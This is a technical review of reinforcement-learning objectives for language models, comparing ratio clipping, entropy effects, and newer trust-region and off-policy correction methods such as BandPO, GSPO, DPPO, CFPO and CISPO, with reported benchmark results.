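Here $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that a token sampled from the current policy has a probability ratio below the lower bound or above the upper bound, respectively. Each expectation averages $-\log\pi$, which measures how surprising a token is, over the corresponding tokens. In the example, $-\log\pi$ is 4.6 for a rare token and the entropy is 0.56, so both brackets are positive, and the lower bound increases entropy while the upper bound decreases it.

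These signs depend on one token dominating the distribution. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions at the start of training and at 92% after 360 steps. In a network with random weights, whose output distribution is almost uniform, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

The proof assumes separate parameters for every context, whereas language models share parameters across contexts. Park and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on Qwen2.5-3B with real mathematics rewards. After a shared first update, they copied the model and its optimiser state and applied the same second update with neither bound, one bound or both. With bounds of equal width, the lower bound raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats and the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015, an effect more than twice as large.

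Clipping can lower entropy even when it affects very few tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, and clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Entropy still fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Their analysis includes a second-order effect that the first-order formula omits. In a choice between two tokens, random rewards without clipping lower entropy if the more likely token has a probability below 0.824 and raise it if that probability is higher.

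Real rewards also reduce entropy by themselves, because they concentrate probability on answers that work. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics. With one update per batch, when clipping cannot act, entropy was 0.12, compared with about 0.37 before training. With four updates per batch and equal bounds it was 0.018. They then varied the bounds, keeping four updates per batch:

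| Permitted ratio | Entropy | Maths, average accuracy | Maths, solved at least once in 64 tries | LiveCodeBench, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| 0.8 to 1.28 (clip-higher) | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% | 11.4% |
| 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% | 8.6% |
| No bounds | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% | 9.4% |

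As the theory predicts, clip-higher and a tighter lower bound raised entropy, while a looser lower bound reduced it slightly. The size of the effect varies between set-ups. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), a width of 0.1 for the lower bound made entropy rise throughout training, whereas widths of 0.2 or more drove it almost to zero.

Removing both bounds worked in Jin and colleagues' experiment but is risky. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on random rewards without clipping. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and performance dropped sharply.

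In principle, the bounds also limit how fast entropy can change. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the ratio of every token in the vocabulary stays within the bounds, the new entropy lies between $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ times the old. With clip-higher's settings, entropy could then fall by at most 20% per batch, but ten such falls in a row would remove 89% of it, so the limit does not prevent a collapse. Clipping also does not enforce the condition, since ratios can overshoot the bounds.

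### When more entropy helps

Higher entropy mostly helps a model solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and has less effect on its average accuracy per attempt. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and tested it on four sets of math problems. Removing the upper bound raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, but average accuracy hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Across 15 combinations of bounds on a smaller model, entropy was strongly associated with solving a problem at least once but not clearly related to average accuracy.

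The table from Jin and colleagues shows the same pattern in mathematics. Clip-higher multiplied entropy by 30, yet average accuracy fell by one point. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by half, but the training data contained only mathematics, so this result measures how well the skill transferred. However, the more entropy collapsed, the more overconfident the models became and the less their probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

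Too much entropy is harmful even when the model has many attempts. A policy that chooses almost at random seldom produces reasoning worth reinforcing. In *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, and entropy grew without control under DAPO. That model solved 40.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 128 attempts, while the model trained using GRPO with equal bounds, whose entropy had collapsed, solved 53.3%. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* also found that accuracy was highest when entropy stayed in a stable range and lower at both extremes.

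The starting model and the difficulty of the data matter too. Chen and colleagues argue that concentrating the policy helps when it already puts most of its probability on correct answers, as a strong model does on easy problems. On hard problems, concentrating it can reinforce wrong answers. In their random-reward runs on past AIME problems, the stronger models QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved steadily in the early epochs, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without meaningful improvement.

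### Bounds that depend on the token's probability

Clip-higher gives every token the same extra 8%, although rare tokens need it most and common tokens can't use it. Other methods compute a separate band for each token. An early version, *DCPO*, limits the ratio's deviation from 1 multiplied by the token's new probability. For a token with old probability $p$, this gives an upper bound of

$$\rho \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + 4\varepsilon_{\text{high}}/p}$$

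with an overall cap of 10. DCPO's average accuracy over 32 attempts on mathematics beat GRPO's on all four models and clip-higher's on three, but it also changed the advantages and the averaging of the loss, so the gains do not isolate the bounds.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, derive both bounds from a divergence budget $\delta$. They ask how far one token's probability can move if the whole distribution may change by at most $\delta$. The cheapest way to raise one token is to shrink all the others by the same factor, which reduces a problem with 100,000 unknowns to one. If the budget applies to the KL divergence of the new policy from the old, the limits on the token's new probability $q$ are the two solutions of

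$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \delta$$

and dividing them by $p$ gives the bounds on the ratio. This equation has no closed-form solution, so BandPO finds the limits numerically, by bisection. Other divergences give explicit formulas. For total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the bounds are $1 \pm \delta/p$. For the chi-squared divergence, which squares the changes, they are $1 \pm \sqrt{\delta(1-p)/p}$.

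Riemannian Isometric Policy Optimization (RIPO), the method of Cai and colleagues, starts from the geometry of the probability space. Near the old policy, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a p_a\,(\rho_a - 1)^2$$

By this measure, a 20% change moves the policy a squared distance 80 times as large for a token at 0.8 as for one at 0.01. RIPO allows each token the same distance, which gives

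$$1 - \sqrt{\delta/p}\ \le\ \rho\ \le\ 1 + \sqrt{\delta/p}$$

where $\delta$ absorbs the constant factor. The table compares the permitted probabilities, using $\delta = 0.05$ for BandPO's KL version and RIPO, the main setting in both papers, and widths of 0.2 for DCPO as an illustration.

| Bounds | Range for a token at 0.01 | Range for a token at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, ε = 0.2 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.72 to 1 |
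| Clip-higher | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0.72 to 1 |
| DCPO | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.60 to 1 |
| BandPO | 0.000025 to 0.078 | 0.78 to 0.969 |
| RIPO | 0 to 0.032 | 0.69 to 1 |

Only BandPO restrains increases in the common token's probability. RIPO's formula is BandPO's chi-squared bound without the factor $1-p$, which accounts for changes in the other tokens' probabilities. At $p = 0.9$, those changes contribute 90% of the chi-squared distance. Cai and colleagues present RIPO as more cautious than PPO with common tokens, which is true at $\delta = 0.02$. At the default of 0.05, however, RIPO's half-width is at least 0.22 for every token, so its bounds are always looser than PPO's with ε = 0.2.

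Both methods beat fixed bounds on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The scores below are accuracies averaged over three competitions for BandPO and seven for RIPO.

| Method | Model | Equal bounds | Clip-higher | New bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BandPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% |
| BandPO | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| BandPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
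| BandPO | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| RIPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| RIPO | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.4% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| RIPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.7% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| RIPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.5% | 30.6% | 38.5% |

RIPO also scored 0.6 to 4.0 points higher than DCPO on all four models it was tested on. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 44.9% in programming and 43.4% in search tasks, compared with 39.7% and 37.7% for GRPO. Neither team tested its method against the other's.

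BandPO's advantage over clip-higher depends on the budget. With budgets of 0.03 and 0.10, BandPO scored 20.4% and 20.3% on the 3-billion-parameter model, slightly below clip-higher, but it still beat clip-higher on the 7-billion-parameter model with both budgets.

Li and colleagues found that BandPO clipped about as many tokens as GRPO, but different ones. Under fixed bounds, about 20% of clipped tokens were rare tokens that hit the upper bound, and under GRPO this share was as high as 60% in the first 50 steps. BandPO reduced it to nearly zero, and its final entropy was 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO. When they loosened BandPO's limits on common tokens to match clip-higher, accuracy fell on all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. They conclude that tighter limits on common tokens matter as well as looser limits on rare ones. However, RIPO at its default setting improved on GRPO without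 any tighter limit on common tokens, which complicates this conclusion.

Letting the probabilities of rare tokens fall further seems to help keep these methods stable. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) varied one bound at a time, giving rare tokens more room and common tokens less. Changing the upper bound this way steadily raised entropy, while changing the lower bound steadily reduced it. BandPO and RIPO widen both sides for rare tokens, so the two effects partly offset each other. When Cai and colleagues gave RIPO a much larger budget above than below, entropy exploded and the AIME 2024 score fell from 43.8% to less than 29%, below GRPO's 31.7%. Clip-higher's approach of widening only the upper side may therefore work only when the difference between the two sides is small.

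### Chat models trained on preferences

None of these studies compares ratio bounds using a reward model trained on human preferences. The closest evidence on chat behaviour comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained models on mathematics rather than preferences and then tested them on IF-Eval, which measures whether answers obey instructions that a program can check. With clip-higher, the average score was 31.4%, compared with 29.8% for equal bounds, but the share of instructions followed at least once in 64 attempts was lower, at 66.2% compared with 70.4%.

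RIPO's bounds also work with PPO's usual value model, which many preference-training systems use. On GSM8K, the bounds raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.1% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 93.2% to 94.4% for one with 14 billion. The reward was again based on checking the final answer.

The entropy mechanism should carry over, because it depends on the shape of the policy's distribution and appears even with random rewards. Park and colleagues saw the same directions under random rewards when they added a KL penalty. The strength of the effect in chat is unknown. Open-ended writing often allows several good next words, so one token may dominate at fewer positions than in mathematics. Clipping may also act too rarely to matter. In the RLHF experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, removing it barely changed the reward. If a trainer makes only one update per batch, the choice of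 bounds has no effect, as *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) also points out.

The benefits may also differ for chat, where a user normally sees one answer. A higher chance of one success in 32 attempts therefore matters less than it does in mathematics, though variety is valuable in creative writing. A looser upper bound would also let the probability of a rare token rise faster when that token exploits an error in the reward model. *DAPO* avoided this problem by using only checked answers. It also dropped the KL penalty because a reasoning model may need to move far from its starting point, whereas RLHF tries to keep the model close to it. A direct test would train the same chat model twice against one reward model, with upper widths of 0.2 and 0.28, then compare human ratings, variety and drift from the reference model.

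## Limits on whole responses and whole distributions

The ratio bounds described so far apply to each sampled token separately. However, the reward is assigned to the whole response, and each update shifts probability across the whole vocabulary, not only at the sampled token. Several newer objectives instead limit how much the policy changes either the probability of the whole response or the distribution over the vocabulary.

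### GSPO: one ratio per response

PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio because the product of the ratios over a long response can become too large or too small to use. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token gives a product of about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that per-token weighting misuses importance sampling, which corrects a mismatch only by averaging over many samples. Training draws one token from each next-token distribution, so the weights mostly add noise, which builds up over a long response. A one-sample weight is still right on average for its own token, so the objection is about variance.

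The paper's method, GSPO, replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token ratios. For response $y_i$ to prompt $x$,

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. GSPO then applies PPO's clipped objective once per response, averaged over the $G$ responses to the prompt:

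$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\Big]$$

The advantage $A_i$ is the same as in GRPO. Because averaging cancels most token-level movement, the bounds must be far narrower than PPO's. The Qwen team set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above 1.

GSPO and PPO clip in different cases. If a well-rewarded response has 1,000 tokens, all with a ratio of 1.01, PPO clips none of them, but GSPO drops the whole response because 1.01 is above its upper bound of 1.0004. If the response instead has 2,000 tokens and only one has changed, with a ratio of 1.5, PPO clips that token, but GSPO keeps everything because $s_i$ is only 1.0002. GSPO therefore limits the average drift per token, and the change it allows in the probability of the whole response grows with length. Its upper bound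 allows that probability to rise by a factor of 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and about 55 at 10,000.

The narrow bounds also mean that weighting by $s_i$ has little effect, since any response inside them has a weight within 0.0004 of 1. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on mathematics by removing the weight and keeping the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The weight $s_i$ is also not an exact importance weight. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that taking the geometric mean reduces the variance but leaves a bias. In practice, GSPO filters out responses whose tokens have drifted too far on average.

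### GSPO against GRPO

The Qwen team compared GSPO with GRPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using verifiable rewards and four minibatches per batch. They carefully tuned GRPO's bounds to 0.2 and 0.27. With the same amount of computation, GSPO reached a higher training reward and scored better on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. The paper gives training curves for only one model and no table of final scores, so the size of GSPO's advantage is less clear than its direction. Qwen later used GSPO for its Qwen3 Instruct, Coder and Thinking models, and *Glasseek* (2026) builds on it to train search agents.

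GSPO's clearest benefit is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A small update can change the router's choices. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts active for a given response changed after each gradient step, which made individual token ratios fluctuate drastically. GRPO converged properly only with Routing Replay, which records the experts the old policy used and makes the current policy reuse them when computing ratios. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay, which requires extra memory and communication, because the fluctuations largely average out over a response.

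Clipping whole responses is coarse. When a response of 5,000 tokens crosses the bound, GSPO discards all 5,000 gradients, including those of tokens whose probabilities barely changed. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit. The second objection is weaker against GSPO in particular, because GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage. For tasks where advantages differ within a response, such as multi-turn dialogues, the Qwen team offers GSPO-token, a variant that keeps the shared ratio but accepts a separate advantage for each token.

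### PPO's test as a one-sample estimate

GSPO still looks only at tokens that the policy sampled. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* starts instead from the quantity that trust-region theory limits, the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions. Total variation can also be written as an average over tokens sampled from the old policy:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_\theta(a) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(a) - 1|\,\big]$$

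PPO checks whether $|\rho_t - 1|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ for the one token it sampled. Up to the factor of a half, it estimates an average from a single draw. A vocabulary of three tokens shows how noisy that is:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Estimate if sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.028 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6.00 | 2.5 |

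The true total variation is 0.05. The estimates average to 0.05, but none of them is close to it, and the estimate from C exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation. The distribution has changed by the same amount whichever token is sampled, but only C's probability ratio falls outside PPO's usual band.

Ratio clipping is consistently too strict on unlikely tokens and too loose on likely ones. In the paper's example, a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although it gained less than 0.01 of probability, whereas a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808 and does not trigger clipping, although it lost 0.19.

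### DPPO step by step

The paper's replacement, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's rule that only movement away from the old policy needs restraint. It changes how the trainer measures distance:

1. For each sampled token, compute the probability ratio $\rho_t$, as in PPO.
2. Check the direction. The token is a candidate for blocking only if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1, or its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 1.
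3. Estimate the divergence $D_t$ between the old and new distributions at that position.
4. If the token is a candidate and $D_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, drop its gradient. Otherwise keep the ordinary gradient of $\rho_t A_t$.

Putting $|\rho_t - 1|$ in place of $D_t$ gives PPO back.

Step 3 is the expensive one, because storing 100,000 probabilities for every position takes too much memory. The cheap solution, the binary approximation, merges all tokens except the sampled one into a single category. Total variation then reduces to

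$$D_t \approx \big|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|$$

which needs nothing that PPO does not already compute. In the three-token example it gives the correct 0.05 for a sample of A or C and 0 for a sample of B. It can miss a change among the other tokens but never overstates one. A finer version tracks the 20 most likely tokens plus the sampled one and merges the rest. In one run with a learned reward, the top 20 held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so little escaped it. The two versions nevertheless performed about equally well on mathematics, which favours the cheaper one. The thresholds were 0.15 or 0.2 for total variation and 0.05 for KL divergence.

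With binary total variation, DPPO amounts to ratio bounds of $1 \pm \delta/p$ for a token with old probability $p$, the same as BandPO's total-variation bounds. At $\delta = 0.15$, a token at 0.01 can rise to 0.16 and one at 0.9 can fall to 0.75. Any token below 0.15 can fall to zero; *DAPO* kept its lower bound tight to prevent this. An ablation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with verifiable rewards, supports loosening both bounds together. Removing only the upper bound for tokens below 0.1 kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower bound sped up early learning, but entropy then collapsed. Removing both gave fast and stable training.

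The paper also extends TRPO's guarantee to undiscounted responses. For at most $T$ tokens and rewards no larger than $\xi$ in absolute value, the true improvement is at least the surrogate's estimate minus

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\big(\max_s D_{\text{TV}}\big)^2$$

For 1,000 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a maximum total variation of 0.001, this term is about 2, which is more than the reward can increase. DPPO's thresholds are 150 to 200 times that total variation. The theorem gives a reason to limit total variation, but the support for DPPO's specific thresholds comes from experiments.

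### Where in the response, and in which direction

The factor $T(T-1)$ arises because a change at one token alters the context of every later token. DPPO nevertheless applies the same threshold to every token. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, make the threshold stricter for early tokens. They also cap the weighted average divergence over every prefix of the response, so later tokens can diverge less if the early ones have diverged a lot. If the cap on the average is a quarter of the token threshold, the error term in their bound also shrinks to a quarter. Their method had the best average on three years of AIME problems at each model size they tested.

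DPPO's direction check has a flaw too, because it still relies on the sampled token alone. Suppose three tokens have moved from probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. The policy samples the second token, and its advantage is positive. Its ratio is 1.2, so DPPO assumes that raising it further will increase the divergence. In fact the extra probability would come mostly from the first token, which has risen too much, and the divergence would shrink. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, derive a formula for the true direction:

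$$\dot D = (\pi_k - p_k) + \sum_i \pi_i\,(p_i - \pi_i)$$

Here $k$ is the sampled token, and $p_i$ and $\pi_i$ are the old and new probabilities. A positive $\dot D$ means that raising the probability of token $k$ increases the KL divergence. In the example, $\dot D$ is about −0.12, so the update should go ahead. The correction requires the top-20 version of DPPO, because the two direction checks agree under binary KL.

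### Penalties in place of a cut-off

PPO and DPPO both switch a token's gradient off at the boundary, so a token that overshoots gets no push back. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the cut-off with a quadratic penalty, which they take from Simple Policy Optimization, a method developed in simulated environments. The objective of clipping-free policy optimization (CFPO) for one token is

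$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

It peaks at $1+\varepsilon$ for a good token and $1-\varepsilon$ for a bad one, exactly at PPO's bounds. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, do the same for DPPO's boundary by multiplying the penalty by the token's old probability $p_t$:

$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,p_t\,(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

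The objective of this method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), peaks where the token's probability has moved by $\delta$. Each of the four gradients is the ordinary gradient, $\rho_t A_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, multiplied by a weight. The table gives this weight for a token with a positive advantage when $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.2$.

| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO | CFPO | DPPO | DRPO |
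|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 5 | 0 | −19 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 to 0.30 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

A negative weight pulls the token back towards the boundary. The penalties also act inside the boundary, where they halve or trim a gradient that PPO leaves unchanged. CFPO's weakness is rare tokens, such as the one in the third row. That token gained only 0.04 of probability, but its weight is −19, and the gradient multiplies that by the ratio of 5. Such tokens are common enough to matter, since 7.8% of tokens in samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less. DRPO's weight always lies between $1 - 1/\delta$ and $1 + 1/\delta$.

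However, Yao and colleagues' main experiments do not match this description well. They set $\delta$ to 12.5, but a probability can move by at most 1. By their formula, the weight then stays between 0.92 and 1.08, so it never turns negative. They attribute most of DRPO's gain to the pull back from outside the boundary, which cannot happen at that setting, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

### Results on preference alignment

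Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B against a learned reward model, changing only the objective. The baseline was clipped training with RLOO, which computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Measure | Before RL | Clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
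| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

The model trained with clipping had slightly better raw chat scores, partly because it wrote longer answers, but it lost more of its existing abilities. CFPO kept response lengths stable. However, CFPO's penalty also slows every update, even inside the bounds, and a policy that changes more slowly drifts less from its starting point. A clipped run with a lower learning rate might have preserved the same abilities, but the experiment did not include one.

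DPPO instead lets the policy move faster. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was trained on the UltraFeedback prompts, DPPO reached a learned reward of 51.3 at step 150, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the untrained model. By step 450 the reward had risen to 70.3, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model. A better trust region around the old policy does not prevent this, because many small steps can still take the policy far from the reference model.

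### Results on reasoning

With verifiable rewards, the main difference between clipping and CFPO is how much reuse of each batch they survive. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models on mathematics with 2 to 16 passes over every batch and measured accuracy on MATH500:

| Model | Objective | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO | 58.0% | 54.4% | 37.0% | 10.0% |
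| 1.5B | CFPO | 54.4% | 53.4% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| 3B | GRPO | 65.6% | 61.2% | 45.0% | 8.0% |
| 3B | CFPO | 65.8% | 67.4% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| 7B | GRPO | 75.0% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 8.0% |
| 7B | CFPO | 75.8% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 75.8% |

The penalty delays collapse but does not rule it out. When training started from the 7-billion-parameter base model instead, CFPO fell to 20.6% at 16 passes. Extra passes also improved accuracy only slightly under either objective, so the stability is most useful to trainers who need to reuse samples heavily to reduce sampling.

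DPPO beat GRPO with clip-higher in five large mathematics set-ups, four of them with mixture-of-experts models. It also outperformed baselines that used a form of routing replay, even when it used none itself. The comparison did not include GSPO, which solves the same problem differently. In a smaller experiment on 1,460 problems that the model could already solve, training without any trust region collapsed. Blocking updates only on bad tokens whose probability had dropped by 0.5 or more was enough to stabilise it, which traced the collapse to no more than 0.5% of updates.

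Yao and colleagues report that DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in all six of their settings, again in mathematics. GRPO and the CFPO penalty often collapsed when the trainer used 8-bit numbers, which make probabilities less precise. Training without a limit did well in some settings, but accuracy dropped during training in three of the six. DPPO matched DRPO in the 8-bit setting only after a search raised its threshold from 0.15 to 0.6.

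### When plain token clipping is enough

With one update per batch, the choice between these objectives makes no difference, as with the clipping bounds. With a few small updates, the differences remain slight, and some favour clipping. After two and four passes, the clipped 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 89.3% and 90.6% on GSM8K, compared with 84.5% and 83.9% for CFPO. The gap for the 1.5-billion-parameter base model was more than 12 points. Çağatan and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker instruction-following under CFPO, which users would also notice.

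Classic RLHF often works in this range, as in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, but the large-scale DPPO runs made four to eight updates per batch. Plain clipping also has well-tested default bounds, whereas GSPO's bounds are a thousandth of the usual size and the best threshold for DPPO varied fourfold between two settings for the same model. A trainer who starts with clipping can monitor the clip fraction for signs that clipping is no longer enough, since it rose sharply before the collapse in Çağatan and colleagues' runs.

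## Training on answers from an older or mismatched copy of the model

PPO and its successors compare the current policy with the policy that sampled the responses. If sampling and training alternate and use the same software, the two policies are identical at the start of each batch. Large training systems rarely work this way, and their two policies differ for two reasons.

Responses can become stale when sampling and training run in parallel. Generating long responses is slow, so the sampler continues generating them while the trainer updates the policy. By the time a response reaches the trainer, the weights that produced it may be several updates old.

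Numerical mismatch arises even when the weights are identical. Most systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give the same token different probabilities, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even a system that generates new samples for every update therefore trains on slightly off-policy data, meaning data from a policy other than the one it updates. The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, where a rounding difference can change which experts the router picks. Sampling in 8-bit precision is faster but increases the mismatch further.

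### Three policies and three ratios

Three policies each assign a probability to a sampled token. The sampler $\mu$ is the generation software running the weights that wrote the response. The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the training software running those same weights. The current policy $\pi_\theta$ is the training software after further updates. Their ratios multiply:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\rho_t}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{k_t}$$

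The update ratio $\rho_t$ is PPO's probability ratio. The mismatch ratio $k_t$ measures only the disagreement between the two programs. If the three probabilities are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.036, then $k_t$ is 1.5, $\rho_t$ is 1.2 and the combined ratio is 1.8.

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured mismatch and staleness separately on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with checkable answers. With an 8-bit sampler, the mismatch stayed near 0.02 nats per token, or about 2%, throughout 40 training steps. Over a long response, it added up to 8.9 nats, a factor of about 7,300. When the sampler instead kept its initial weights, the gap due to staleness grew a hundredfold.

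The mismatch may stay constant only in short runs on small models. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, proves that under certain conditions each update multiplies the mismatch by at least a fixed factor above 1. In the report's GRPO training, the mismatch grew rapidly, along with the size of the gradients. Ring-1T is a mixture-of-experts model, whereas Li and colleagues trained dense models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

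### One token through four objectives

If a token has a positive advantage and an update ratio of 6, PPO's clip removes its gradient. Three newer methods treat extreme ratios differently.

CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization), from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), caps the weight and keeps the gradient. Its objective for one token is

$$\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\,c)\big)\,A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

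where sg (stop-gradient) tells the trainer to treat the weight as a fixed number when differentiating. The gradient is then $\min(\rho_t, c)\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which equals PPO's inside the clipping bounds but never drops to zero outside them.

Yao and colleagues' remedy, truncated importance sampling (TIS), keeps PPO's clip and multiplies each token's term by $\min(k_t, C)$. IcePop, from *Every Step Evolves*, multiplies the term by $k_t$ if $k_t$ lies between two limits and by zero otherwise.

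The weight on $A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ therefore depends on which factor makes the ratio 6. The table gives the weight when one factor is 6 and the other is 1.

| Method | Bounds | Update ratio is 6 | Mismatch ratio is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact importance weight | None | 6 | 6 |
| PPO | $\rho_t$ from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| CISPO | Combined ratio at most 4 | 4 | 4 |
| TIS | $k_t$ at most 2, plus PPO's clip | 0 | 2 |
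| IcePop | $k_t$ from 0.5 to 5, plus PPO's clip | 0 | 0 |

PPO gives the mismatched token a weight of 1 because its formula does not contain $k_t$. Some trainers skip the extra pass that computes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and divide by the sampler's recorded probability instead. PPO's clip then acts on the combined ratio and blocks the token in both cases. The CISPO row also uses the combined ratio.

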